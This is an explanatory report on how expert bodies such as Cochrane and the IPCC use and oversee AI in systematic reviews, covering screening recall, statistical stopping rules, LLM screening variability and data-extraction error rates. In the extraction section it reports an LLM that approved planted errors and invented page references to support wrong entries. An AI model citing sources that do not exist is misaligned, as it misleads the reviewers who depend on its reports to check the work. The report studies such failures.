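# Oversight of AI systems that aggregate evidence for expert consensus bodies

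## How expert bodies weigh evidence and where AI enters

Evidence synthesis is the work of finding, appraising and combining existing studies by a stated method, so that decision-makers can draw on all the research rather than whichever paper they happen to know. Much of it is done by consensus bodies, which are organisations whose experts issue a joint judgement on what the evidence shows, for others to act on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body of 195 governments, does this for climate science, and Cochrane, an international network of researchers, does it for health care. Agencies that license drugs or set limits on chemicals in food also do it, and their decisions have legal force.

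Expert bodies now use software to sort search results, copy figures out of papers and draft text. How much harm a mistake can do depends on the step at which the software makes it and on who looks at the output afterwards.

### The steps of a systematic review

The systematic review is the strictest common form of evidence synthesis. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describes it as an attempt to gather every study that meets preset criteria and use them to answer one specific question. One example in the handbook is whether compression stockings prevent blood clots in people on long flights.

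The team first writes a protocol, a plan that fixes the question, the criteria for including studies and the analysis. Reviewers usually know some of the literature already, and without a plan they could unintentionally choose criteria that favor the studies they like. The team then searches for studies, aiming for high recall (the share of relevant studies that it finds) and accepting low precision (the share of retrieved records that are relevant). It also looks for unpublished and non-English work, because studies that find no effect are less likely to reach English-language journals.

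During screening, reviewers decide which records meet the criteria, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. They may go through tens of thousands of records to find a handful of studies, as Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) note in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*. They copy each included study's characteristics and results into a structured table (data extraction). They also judge how far the study's design or conduct may have distorted the result (risk of bias). In a stocking trial, for instance, the person scoring swollen ankles may have known who wore the stockings. If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis combines them into one pooled estimate, usually a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Finally, the team rates how certain the whole body of evidence is.

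Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. Its *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently which studies to include, so that a second person can catch mistakes and one person's biases don't determine the selection. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, a second person is desirable but not mandatory. Lasserson and colleagues also expect at least two people to extract the data and rate the certainty of the evidence independently.

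*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which participants on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform each judged 100 abstracts and were scored against two published reviews. If two such screeners erred independently, and either could keep a record in, the pair would miss under 2 percent of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.13). Real pairs presumably miss somewhat more, because the same vague abstract can mislead both. The same reasoning applies when the second screener is a program, which helps only to the extent that its misses differ from the person's. Two people working together can still make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite studies in which around 15 percent of extracted data items contained errors, most of them minor.

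### Rating certainty with GRADE

For the last step, Cochrane and more than 100 other organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each outcome gets its own rating, so a single review can report high certainty about clots and low certainty about swelling.

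Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because the groups in them may have differed from the outset. (With a newer tool for judging such studies, reviewers may start at high, but they should then normally take off two levels for the same reason.) Reviewers go on to consider five domains, and take off one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one:

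- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how the studies were run, such as poor concealment of who would get which treatment, or heavy loss of participants.
- **Inconsistency:** results that differ widely between studies with no good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** studies of somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** too few participants or events, and so a wide confidence interval.
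- **Publication bias:** signs that studies with unwelcome results never appeared.

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mostly for non-randomised studies, when the effect is very large, when it grows with the dose, or when the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller.

For clots without symptoms, nine trials of stockings with 2,637 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.10. Reviewers multiplied this by the risk without stockings, 10 in 1,000, to show travellers that their risk with stockings would be 1 in 1,000. They rated this evidence high. For clots in surface veins, the risk ratio was 0.45, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.13. A ratio above 1 means stockings increase the risk, so the data did not rule out a small increase, and reviewers lowered the rating to moderate. They rated the evidence on swelling low because nobody had validated the measure and the people doing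 the measuring were not blinded.

GRADE ratings are still judgements, and the structure mainly requires reviewers to write down their reasons. The levels are also coarse. If an extraction mistake had moved that upper limit from 1.13 to 0.98, the stated reason for the downgrade would no longer have applied.

### How an IPCC report comes about

The IPCC does no research of its own, and its reports are broader than any systematic review. A steering committee described the process in the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the panel has not endorsed. Governments agree on a report's scope, then they and observer organisations nominate five or six people for every author position. Elected scientists in each of three Working Groups choose among the nominees. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now under way, they chose 664 people, including the editors who oversee the review.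 Each chapter has 10 to 20 authors.

IPCC authors write a rough draft for internal use, then a first-order draft that outside experts review, then a second-order draft that experts and governments review together. They must respond to every outside comment by accepting it or explaining why they did not, and the IPCC publishes all comments and responses. The three main reports in the last cycle drew about 199,000 comments, according to *Introduction to IPCC processes* (Ürge-Vorsatz, 2026). After a final government draft, the panel meets to accept the report of 2,000 to 3,000 pages as a whole and negotiate the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Authors may then adjust the long report to fit the approved summary. The process can take three to four years.

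Authors express how sure they are of their findings in a fixed vocabulary called calibrated language. They base confidence (for example, "high confidence") on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the literature agrees. Confidence is highest when the evidence is strong and agreement is high. Where authors can put a probability on a finding, they use likelihood terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66 percent. Evidence counts as more robust when several independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion. If several lines rest on one dataset, or if one tool selected all the papers, they are not fully independent and can contain a shared error, which repeats because it has a common source and which averaging does not remove.

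IPCC chapters mostly do not follow the steps of a systematic review. According to the IPCC briefing, traditional literature reviews remain the dominant approach to empirical evidence, often without a written protocol. Without a protocol, software is harder to oversee. In a Cochrane review, people can check what a screening tool missed by comparing its choices with the protocol's criteria, but many IPCC chapters have no such criteria to check against.

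A regulator's review differs from both. The company that wants to sell a drug or a pesticide assembles the evidence and submits it as a dossier, whereas a Cochrane team does its own search. The law commonly sets a deadline, and the decision binds the company, which may challenge it in court. Lasserson and colleagues point out that systematic reviews used in such decisions have to hold up as auditable processes under legal examination. A step that nobody can reconstruct is therefore a bigger problem in a regulatory decision than in a journal article.

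### Why the bodies want the tools

Systematic reviews take a long time to produce. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 completed reviews from an international register and found that they took a mean of 67.3 weeks to finish and publish. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Pan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) studied 186 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for health. It gives the median time from protocol to publication as 2.4 years in the text but 21 months in the table. Either is long enough for new studies to appear. Teams also underestimate how long a review will take. In *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025), which covers reviews of animal studies, teams expected to need a median of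 6.8 months and took 11.5 to reach submission.

The IPCC briefing estimates that the climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, so it more than doubles within one seven-year assessment cycle. About as many new studies now appear in a single year as the panel assessed in its first four cycles combined. The last set of reports cited some 60,000 references. For literature screening, the briefing mentions a scale of 50,000 records. At thirty seconds per record, a person would need more than 400 hours to screen them, and independent double screening would take twice as many, before anyone had read a full paper.

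Many reviewers have already tried automation tools. Tahmasebi and colleagues, who are testing AI tools in a Cochrane trial called CESAR, cite a survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89 percent had used an automation tool, most often for screening, and most reported that it saved time. Many had abandoned tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed. The 89 percent includes anyone who had ever used a tool, and the survey predates the spread of large language models, so it is weak evidence about how much of today's work uses AI.

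### The kinds of AI and where each is used

People in this field use "AI" loosely. In a joint statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and two similar organisations, Flemyng (2025) applies the term to everything from rule-based automation to generative models. The differences matter for oversight because these tools fail in different ways.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort records into categories such as relevant and irrelevant. Cochrane has used AI to identify reports of randomised trials for more than a decade, and its *Data and tools* gives the trial classifier a sensitivity, or recall, of 99 percent. That figure applies only to identifying reports of randomised trials, which is a separate task from deciding whether a trial belongs in a particular review.

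A text-similarity model, or embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can find related papers even when they use different languages or terms, though it may fail to separate two distinct scientific concepts.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can classify, extract, summarise and write. Because they need no training examples for a specific task, they are far easier to start using than a classifier. They also produce false statements that sound confident, and they can give different answers to the same question on different days. One remedy is retrieval, in which the system first fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, and the LLM uses them to answer and cites them. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*,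 expect this to reduce invented claims but warn that the model can still misread the passages.

An agent is an LLM that carries out a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading, running code and writing up results. Errors compound across the sequence. If each of six steps is correct 95 percent of the time and errors go uncorrected, all six are correct only about 74 percent of the time.

| Step | Where AI comes in |
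|---|---|
| Protocol | LLMs suggest questions and wording |
| Search | Text-similarity models find related papers and duplicates; agents run searches |
| Screening | Classifiers and LLMs sort records |
| Data extraction | LLMs fill in tables, with retrieval to show the source passage |
| Risk of bias | Classifiers and LLMs propose ratings |
| Meta-analysis | Ordinary statistical software; agents can write and run the code |
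| Certainty or confidence | LLMs and smaller specialised models, mostly in research |
| Drafting and review | LLMs summarise and translate; classifiers route review comments |

The row on certainty is the contested one. The steering committee behind the IPCC briefing lists "confidence calibration" among the possible uses of small language models, but states a page later that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. It attributes such limits to the systems' architecture and does not expect incremental progress to remove them. That is a strong claim about a technology that, in the committee's own words, is evolving faster than the IPCC can conduct assessments.

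Buck and colleagues raise an objection that would stand even if the software never made a mistake. The IPCC exists to produce a consensus that is scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate, and part of its value lies in hundreds of researchers and then 195 governments reasoning their way to it together. AI might summarise the literature very well and still undermine that process.

### Two senses of oversight

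"Oversight" can mean checking individual outputs, as when a reviewer reads a record that the classifier rejected or compares an extracted number with the paper. It can also mean governing which tools people may use, for which steps and on what conditions. Flemyng's joint statement is oversight of this second kind, and so is the guidance on how authors may use AI for the IPCC's coming report on cities.

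Rules for using AI and human checking of its outputs depend on each other. A rule that a human must verify every output achieves little if that person has 50,000 outputs to check before a deadline. The IPCC briefing raises the concern that authors will accept results by default under pressure of volume or time. A person who reviews only the records a tool has kept will also never see the ones it wrongly rejected, so someone has to decide beforehand that a sample of the rejected records will be checked too.

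Governance is also slow in intergovernmental bodies. Buck and colleagues point out that any comprehensive AI policy for the IPCC needs the consensus of its member governments in plenary. The IPCC (2026) listed a review of its general rules of procedure as a key agenda item for its March 2026 meeting in Bangkok.

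## Finding and screening studies

Reviewers have used software for screening longer than for any other judgement in a review, and its mistakes there are hard to notice. Someone reading the full text will catch an irrelevant paper that the tool wrongly kept, but probably nobody will look again at a relevant paper it wrongly rejected, and every later step will go ahead without that paper. Reviewers can check a sample of the rejected records, but they need a surprisingly large sample to prove much.

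Review teams mostly use one of three methods to screen records. A classifier can score every record and apply a fixed cut-off, an active-learning program can re-rank the unread records as a reviewer labels others, or an LLM can sort records by written criteria. The methods differ most in who decides how many missed studies are acceptable.

### Recall, precision and work saved

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records and 100 of them are relevant. A tool screens them with 95 percent recall and 90 percent specificity (the share of irrelevant records it rejects).

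| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool keeps | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Tool rejects | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Recall = relevant records kept ÷ all relevant records = 95 ÷ 100 = 95%
- Precision = relevant records kept ÷ all records kept = 95 ÷ 1,085 ≈ 9%
- Work saved = records rejected ÷ all records = 8,915 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 89%

The low precision of 9 percent mostly reflects how rare the relevant records are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records had been relevant, the same tool would have kept 950 relevant and 900 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 51 percent.

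Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small LLM on a few hundred of their own labelled abstracts from a real review of generative AI in computer science teaching. On a test set in which 17 of 56 records were relevant, the model had 89 percent precision and 94 percent recall. On the remaining 8,277 records, of which only 34 were relevant, precision fell to 2.7 percent, while recall fell only to 91 percent. The model kept roughly 1,150 records to find 31 relevant ones and missed three, which still greatly reduced the amount of reading. Overall accuracy would be useless here, because a program that rejected all 8,277 records would have been right 99.6 percent of the time.

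### Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials

About 90 percent of Cochrane reviews aim to include only randomised trials, so a program that discards everything else can save work across thousands of reviews. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* (2025) reports that often only 7 percent of the records from a standard search for trials are actually trials.

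In *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (2021), Thomas, McDonald and colleagues describe how they built Cochrane's classifier. The program turns each record's title and abstract into a long row of 0s and 1s that mark which words and short phrases occur. Two support vector machines then score the row. These models look for the boundary that best separates two groups of labelled examples. A formula then combines the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which approximates the probability that the record reports a trial. The examples came from Cochrane's crowdsourcing volunteers, who had labelled 280,620 records.

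Cochrane's search specialists gave recall priority over saving work, and required at least 99 percent before anyone knew how much work the classifier would save. To set the cut-off, Thomas and colleagues took 49,025 older records that another team had checked against the full papers, ranked them by the classifier's score, and went down the list until they had captured 99 percent of the trials. With that cut-off, the classifier discarded 58 percent of the records, and about one in 12 of those it kept was a trial.

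Thomas and colleagues then tested it on 44,007 studies that Cochrane reviews had already included, and it missed 224 of them, or 0.5 percent. The missed studies affected 178 of 4,296 reviews. They did not measure whether any review's conclusions would have changed. They point out that reviewers also check reference lists and contact researchers, and would probably have found some of these studies anyway.

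The 99.5 percent recall holds only for records with a title of at least 15 characters and an abstract of at least 400. Cochrane sends shorter records to people. When Thomas and colleagues ran all 58,283 studies through the classifier regardless of length, recall fell to 93.8 percent, which they call unacceptably low. Subtracting one result from the other suggests a recall of only about 76 percent for the studies with short or missing abstracts. The classifier's safety therefore depends largely on a separate routing rule, and a team that uses the classifier without that rule will get much worse results.

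### Active learning

One classifier for randomised trials can serve many reviews because "randomised trial" means the same thing in all of them. Most inclusion criteria are specific to one review, so active learning builds a new model for each review.

*When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) explains the screening loop in ASReview, a widely used tool. A reviewer labels a small starting set of records. The program fits a model to those labels, ranks the unread records by predicted relevance and presents the top one. The reviewer labels it, the program re-ranks the rest, and the cycle repeats. The reviewer makes every decision to include or exclude, while the program controls only the order. Nobody sets a cut-off in advance, so the point at which the reviewer stops reading acts as the threshold, and everything further down the list is excluded.

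Reviews differ widely in how early a reviewer could safely stop screening, and a reviewer in the middle of a live review doesn't know which kind it is. Kempny and colleagues simulated 35,000 screenings of five finished reviews. The last relevant study turned up after an average of 2.9 percent of the records in the easiest review and 76.9 percent in the hardest.

Many reviewers stop screening after a run of irrelevant records. Kempny and colleagues mention a team that stopped after 100 in a row, having screened about 2,900 of 35,353 records. The team then checked reference lists and found more relevant papers among the unread records. In the simulations, no single run length worked for all five reviews. The longest gap between two relevant studies averaged 2 percent of the records in one review and 31 percent in another.

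Another common rule is to estimate the number of relevant records from an initial random sample and stop screening once that many have been found. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how this rule would perform with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a sample of 1,000. In 48 percent of cases, the estimate is too low and the reviewer stops before reaching 95 percent recall. In 29 percent, the estimate is so high that the reviewer never reaches it and reads every record. In the remaining 23 percent, the rule saves work and achieves 95 percent recall.

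Counting irrelevant records in a row can mislead reviewers about recall. A long run is evidence that only a small proportion of the unread records are relevant, but recall depends on how many relevant records are missed. If 2 percent of the unread records are relevant, stopping there misses 10 studies when 500 records are left and 300 when 15,000 are left.

### A statistical test for stopping

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's solution is to stop following the ranked list at some point and draw from the unread records at random. The reviewer first chooses a target recall T and a confidence level, usually 95 percent for both. Let A be the number of relevant records found before the random draws begin, and N the number still unread at that point. The reviewer draws n of these N records and finds that k are relevant.

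The test starts from the pessimistic hypothesis that recall is still below the target. For that to be true, the N unread records must have contained at least K relevant ones, where

K = (A + k) ÷ T − A + 1, rounded down.

The next step is to calculate how likely such a poor catch would be if K of the N records really were relevant:

p = P(X ≤ k), where X follows a hypergeometric distribution with parameters N, K and n.

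The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of finding each possible number of relevant records in a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite set. If p is below 5 percent, the reviewer rejects the pessimistic hypothesis and stops. Otherwise, the reviewer keeps drawing. When no relevant record has turned up (k = 0), p is approximately (1 − n/N)^K, which is easy to calculate by hand. The formula doesn't include the ranking model, so a bad model makes screening take longer but doesn't make the test less reliable.

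By the same reasoning, finding no relevant studies in a sample of rejected records proves little about recall. In the example above, the tool found 95 relevant studies and rejected 8,915 records. Suppose the team checks 300 of the rejected records at random and finds nothing relevant. A common shortcut (three divided by the sample size) puts the upper 95 percent bound at 1 percent of the rejected records, or about 89 missed studies. The exact hypergeometric bound is 87, so the tool's recall could be as low as about 52 percent. Even if the tool had missed 20 studies, for a recall of 83 percent, a sample of 300 would include none of them about half the time.

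To show that recall is at least 95 percent, the team has to rule out six missed studies. It would need to check about 3,500 of the 8,915 records and find none relevant, which would reduce the work saved from 89 percent to 54 percent. Because the tool missed five studies, a sample of that size would have a more than 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the team would then have to keep sampling.

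The test requires a lot of extra screening whenever relevant records are rare. In one computer science review that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used, the simulated reviewer had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers with 5,029 records unread. To reject the hypothesis that three or more of those records were relevant, the reviewer would have to screen roughly 3,180 more, even if every one was irrelevant. Across their 21 datasets, the test saved 15 percent of the work on average and missed the target in about 3 percent of runs. A variant that treats the most recently ranked records as a random sample saved 17 percent and missed the target in 1 percent of runs. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41 percent but missed the target in 39 percent of runs.

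Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only one that never stopped before its recall target. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records gave an average recall of 34 percent. With a 95 percent target, reviewers using the test read on average another 34 percent of the remaining records after they had reached the target. Müller-Hansen co-developed the test and is also an author of the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful, although the code is public. The comparison also excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 records or very few relevant ones, where the test saves the least work.

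Few reviewers use a statistical criterion to decide when to stop screening. Repke and colleagues name five well-known screening platforms, and only NACSOS has such a criterion built in. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined reviews from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an environmental counterpart, and found 96 in which software had excluded records without a person reading them. Reviewers did not state their stopping rule in 57 of these reviews, and they discussed how the exclusions might have weakened their results in only seven. Readers of most of these reviews therefore cannot estimate recall.

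### Screening by large language model

An LLM takes the review's criteria and a record's title and abstract, and returns a decision to include or exclude the record, sometimes with a verdict on each criterion. The team usually has no numerical threshold to set, so how strictly the LLM screens depends on the wording of its instructions.

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) used all 23 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal to test prompts with increasing bias towards inclusion, from "none" to "extreme". On a development set of 800 records, GPT-3.5 with a "heavy" bias found every relevant record but also kept 61 percent of the irrelevant ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with no such bias found 82 percent of the relevant records and kept 3 percent of the irrelevant ones. Whoever writes the prompt therefore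 sets the threshold for inclusion, perhaps without realising it, and can't aim for a recall of 99 percent without labelled records to test against.

Other evaluations vary different parts of the set-up. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) compared 515 prompts on open-weight models. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) refined its prompts with recall as the first priority. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared people with LLMs on a fuzzy psychological question, the meaning of gaze in social life. The largest collection of reviews is in Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*

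| Evaluation | What it tested | Reviews | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues | Five models, each with its chosen prompt; 119,695 records | 23, medical | 76–100% across models |
| *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* | 515 prompts on open-weight models | 4, medical | Mean 84%, standard deviation 17 points |
| *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* | Three models; 11,389 records | 5, medical and economic | 90–100% for two models, 77–89% for the third |
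| Yamoah and colleagues | One small model trained on the review's own labels; 8,277 records | 1, education | 91% |
| Figalová and colleagues | Seven runs of GPT and Gemini models; 1,131 records | 1, psychology | 66–84% (people: 82–83%) |
| Huotala and colleagues | Nine models; 34,528 records | 24, software engineering | Mean 51%; 15–82% across reviews |

The subject and the criteria seem to explain more of this spread than the choice of model does. Huotala and colleagues found larger differences between reviews than between models. They also ran eight then-leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a 5 percent sample. These missed 59 percent of the relevant records, while seven older models missed 49 percent. The newer models were somewhat more precise, so they had mostly become stricter. Most of them ran at a low reasoning setting, and the test used their yes-or-no verdicts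 without adjustment. The result is good evidence that a more capable model doesn't automatically screen better, but weaker evidence about the recall a team could reach by instructing the same models to keep doubtful records.

Some of the misses are due to the screening criteria. Several of the software engineering reviews had criteria about publication year or venue, which an abstract rarely mentions. But when Huotala and colleagues removed such criteria and clarified others, recall improved only slightly.

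The high scores also need careful interpretation. Sanghera and colleagues' 23 reviews contained only 271 relevant records in total, and nine of the reviews had five or fewer. A tool that finds four out of four relevant studies has a measured recall of 100 percent, but a tool with a true recall of 47 percent would do that one time in 20. Sanghera and colleagues also had three researchers screen the 800-record set. The researchers found only 72 to 78 percent of the relevant records, fewer than several of the models did. However, they were unfamiliar with the reviews, and their choices were scored against the original authors' final list, which was drawn up after reading full papers.

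Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on the same files to see how much an LLM's answers vary between runs. Recall was 83 percent both times, but the two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, including 29 eligible studies that one run kept and the other rejected. When they submitted all the records in one file instead of batches of about 100, recall was only 67 percent. Naming the model in a methods section is therefore not enough to make the screening reproducible.

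Their data also bear on whether software can replace the second human screener. Two screeners who each find 83 percent of the eligible studies would together find 97 percent if their errors were independent. One person plus GPT-5.4 found 97 percent, and the two human workflows together found 98 percent. Two runs of GPT-5.4 found only 87 percent, because they mostly missed the same studies. Combining different models may also help less than one would hope, since Huotala and colleagues found high agreement between models that missed about half the relevant papers. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the human pair, because a study could count as eligible only if someone had read it in full, and the screenings that decided which papers to read included both human ones but only two of the LLM runs.

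### Machine maps of the climate literature

The IPCC struggles more with the volume of research than with finding the last few trials on a narrow question. Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021) made an influential early attempt to deal with this in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*. They labelled a sample of abstracts by hand and used it to train BERT, an early language model, to recognise papers on observed climate impacts and sort them by type. They then matched the places in those papers to a grid of temperature and rainfall changes that climate scientists attribute to human activity. They inferred that attributable impacts may be occurring across 80 percent of the world's land area, where 85 percent of people live.

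They estimated that 102,160 papers were relevant, with a range from about 65,000 to 164,000. That 2.5-fold range would be far too wide for a Cochrane review, where each missed trial could matter. It is more tolerable for a map meant to show where evidence is plentiful or scarce, as long as the classifier errs about equally often everywhere. The map counts papers that a model predicted to be relevant, and nobody had appraised most of them, so a dense area indicates a lot of research but not necessarily strong evidence.

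Later maps have applied the approach to other topics the IPCC assesses. Lück, Callaghan and colleagues (2025) found 28,976 studies on removing carbon dioxide from the air, three to four times as many as earlier work had suggested. Callaghan and colleagues (2025) mapped about 85,000 papers on climate policy and designed the map so that new papers can be added continuously. An IPCC author could use such a map to look for neglected literature before writing, which is much safer than using it to decide what to leave out.

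### Which studies go missing

If a tool lost 5 percent of studies at random, the main harm would be a slightly less precise conclusion. Losses concentrated in one kind of study can also shift a pooled estimate, and an overall recall figure can hide them. Suppose 90 of the 100 relevant studies in the earlier example have full English abstracts and 10 do not, and the tool finds 88 of the first group and 7 of the second. Overall recall is still 95 percent, but the tool has missed 30 percent of the studies without full English abstracts and only about 2 percent of those with them.

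Thomas and colleagues trained Cochrane's classifier almost exclusively on English records and warn that it may not work for other languages. They also found that it was much more likely to miss older trials, and suspect that this is partly because researchers used to describe their methods less clearly in abstracts. If so, the classifier could also be more likely to miss recent trials from places with weaker reporting standards.

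Records without abstracts are another problem, and evaluators often remove them before testing. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 such records, nearly 7 percent of those their searches found, so their recall figures don't cover them. Missing abstracts are presumably more common among older papers and those in small regional journals. A team using an LLM in a real review has to decide how to handle these records, and the cautious choice is to have a person check them, as Cochrane does.

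Databases affect the outcome before screening starts. In the 2021 climate map, robust evidence of potentially attributable impacts was twice as prevalent in high-income as in low-income countries. Some of that gap surely reflects where scientists have done research, but a study in Portuguese or in a journal that the major databases don't index also has little chance of reaching the classifier. The map alone can't show how much each cause contributes. Since IPCC authors base confidence partly on the amount of evidence, a finding about a poor region could receive a lower rating in part because the search and the classifier missed local studies.

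In active learning, Repke and colleagues often saw the ranked list yield no relevant records for a while and then a new batch of them. They hypothesize that the model had exhausted one cluster of similar papers before it reached another. Studies that use different vocabulary because they come from another discipline or region would be likely to form one of these late clusters, and a reviewer who stopped screening before reaching it would miss all of them.

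Models also depend on earlier reviewers' decisions, which serve as training labels and as answer keys for evaluation. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (2025) warns that manual labels probably contain errors caused by fatigue and a tendency to include too much. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, had a model screen records that single experts had already labelled, and an expert then re-examined the disagreements. Among 3,833 records in their training set, this changed 114 of the original decisions, or about 3 percent. In an earlier check, the model's disagreements had flagged 11 of 14 labelling errors that the team already knew about. This use of a model is promising, but it cannot catch a study that both the expert and the model wrongly rejected.

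Most of the recall figures above have the same gap. Thomas and colleagues tested the trial classifier on studies that earlier searches had found, so the test left out any trial that every search missed. In Figalová and colleagues' review, all four screenings that selected papers for full reading rejected the same 209 records. A later LLM run kept 13 of these, and on a second look two of the 13 should have gone on to full reading. Nobody knows how many of the rest are eligible.

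Thomas and colleagues did not break their losses down by language or country. A single review usually has too few studies for a useful breakdown. If it has 10 relevant studies in languages other than English and the tool finds all 10, the 95 percent lower bound on recall is still only 74 percent. Cochrane's set of 44,007 included studies is large enough to give a much tighter bound.

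## Extracting data and judging study quality

Once a team has chosen its studies, someone has to enter the data from each paper into a table. Errors at this step are easier to find than missed studies, because anyone can check the table against the paper. They are still common, though, and published error rates vary widely for both people and software, partly because evaluators count different things as errors.

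### From a paper to a table

The extractor first locates the relevant passage or table. This can take judgement, since a trial may give one number of participants in its abstract and a lower one in its results, after some people dropped out. The next steps are to read the value and convert it to the form the analysis needs. Suppose a trial reports the average ankle swelling of 64 travellers with a standard error of 0.5, and the meta-analysis needs a standard deviation. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, while the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, so

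standard deviation = standard error × √n = 0.5 × √64 = 4

An extractor who enters 0.5 as the standard deviation has copied the right number but mislabeled it, which makes the trial look far more precise than it is. The last step is to record the page or table the value came from so that a second person can check it.

Software can fail at each of these steps. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cuts a paper into overlapping segments of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A text-similarity model picks the three segments closest to the question, and an LLM chooses an answer from a fixed list. If the answer is in any other segment, the LLM never receives it. The program also reads only running text, so it misses information in tables and figures, where trial results usually appear. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature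 Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) avoided selecting segments by sending whole PDFs to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. But OpenAI's software still had to convert each PDF to text, and the researchers suspect that it lost some tables, footnotes and multi-column passages.

LLMs can also cite a source for an answer that has none. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table that people had filled in, then asked an LLM to check it. The LLM approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed the swapped rows and columns, which put wrong entries in 40 cells, and cited page numbers to support those entries. It also approved three of four random snippets of text and invented page references for two of them. The page numbers an LLM gives are therefore useful only if someone checks them.

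Items such as the country, study design and sample size are mostly easy to extract, because papers tend to state them outright. Outcomes are harder, because two trials may define "serious infection" differently, report it at different times, or show it only in a graph that the extractor has to measure. Subgroup results are often scattered across the text and supplementary files. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight studies. Measured against one of the reviews, the other two had copied 8 to 17 percent of results inaccurately, depending on the outcome, and had selected different data in 8 to 42 percent of cases.

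### How often people make mistakes

Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a figure of around 15 percent for extraction errors and link to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review of six methodological studies. That review gives no overall rate of 15 percent. Its nearest match is an experiment by Horton and colleagues, in which extractors got about 14 to 16 percent of items wrong and omitted another 10 to 12 percent. With omissions included, the error rate was about a quarter, and it differed little with the extractors' experience.

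A later experiment fits the figure better. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people extracted data from six articles each. The error rate was 15 percent when two people worked independently and then settled their differences, 16 percent when one person extracted and the other verified, and 17 percent when the pair also used software that linked each item to its place in the article. Two investigators produced the answer key, and both omissions and any difference from the key counted as errors. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, by E, Saldanha and colleagues, analysed individuals' answers from this kind of experiment before anyone reconciled them. For outcomes and results, the omission rate was 45 percent and the rate of wrong entries was only 5 percent.

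Fifteen percent is a reasonable round number for the errors that remain after two people have worked on a paper, if every omission and small discrepancy counts as an error. It isn't the share of numbers in published reviews that are wrong.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 10,386 trial entries from 201 published reviews of side effects against the original sources and could not reproduce the data for 17 percent of the entries. An entry counted as a mismatch if any of its four numbers (the events and participants in each group) did not match, so the share of individual numbers that failed to match could be anywhere from about 4 to 17 percent. At least 83 percent of the reviews had reported using two extractors.

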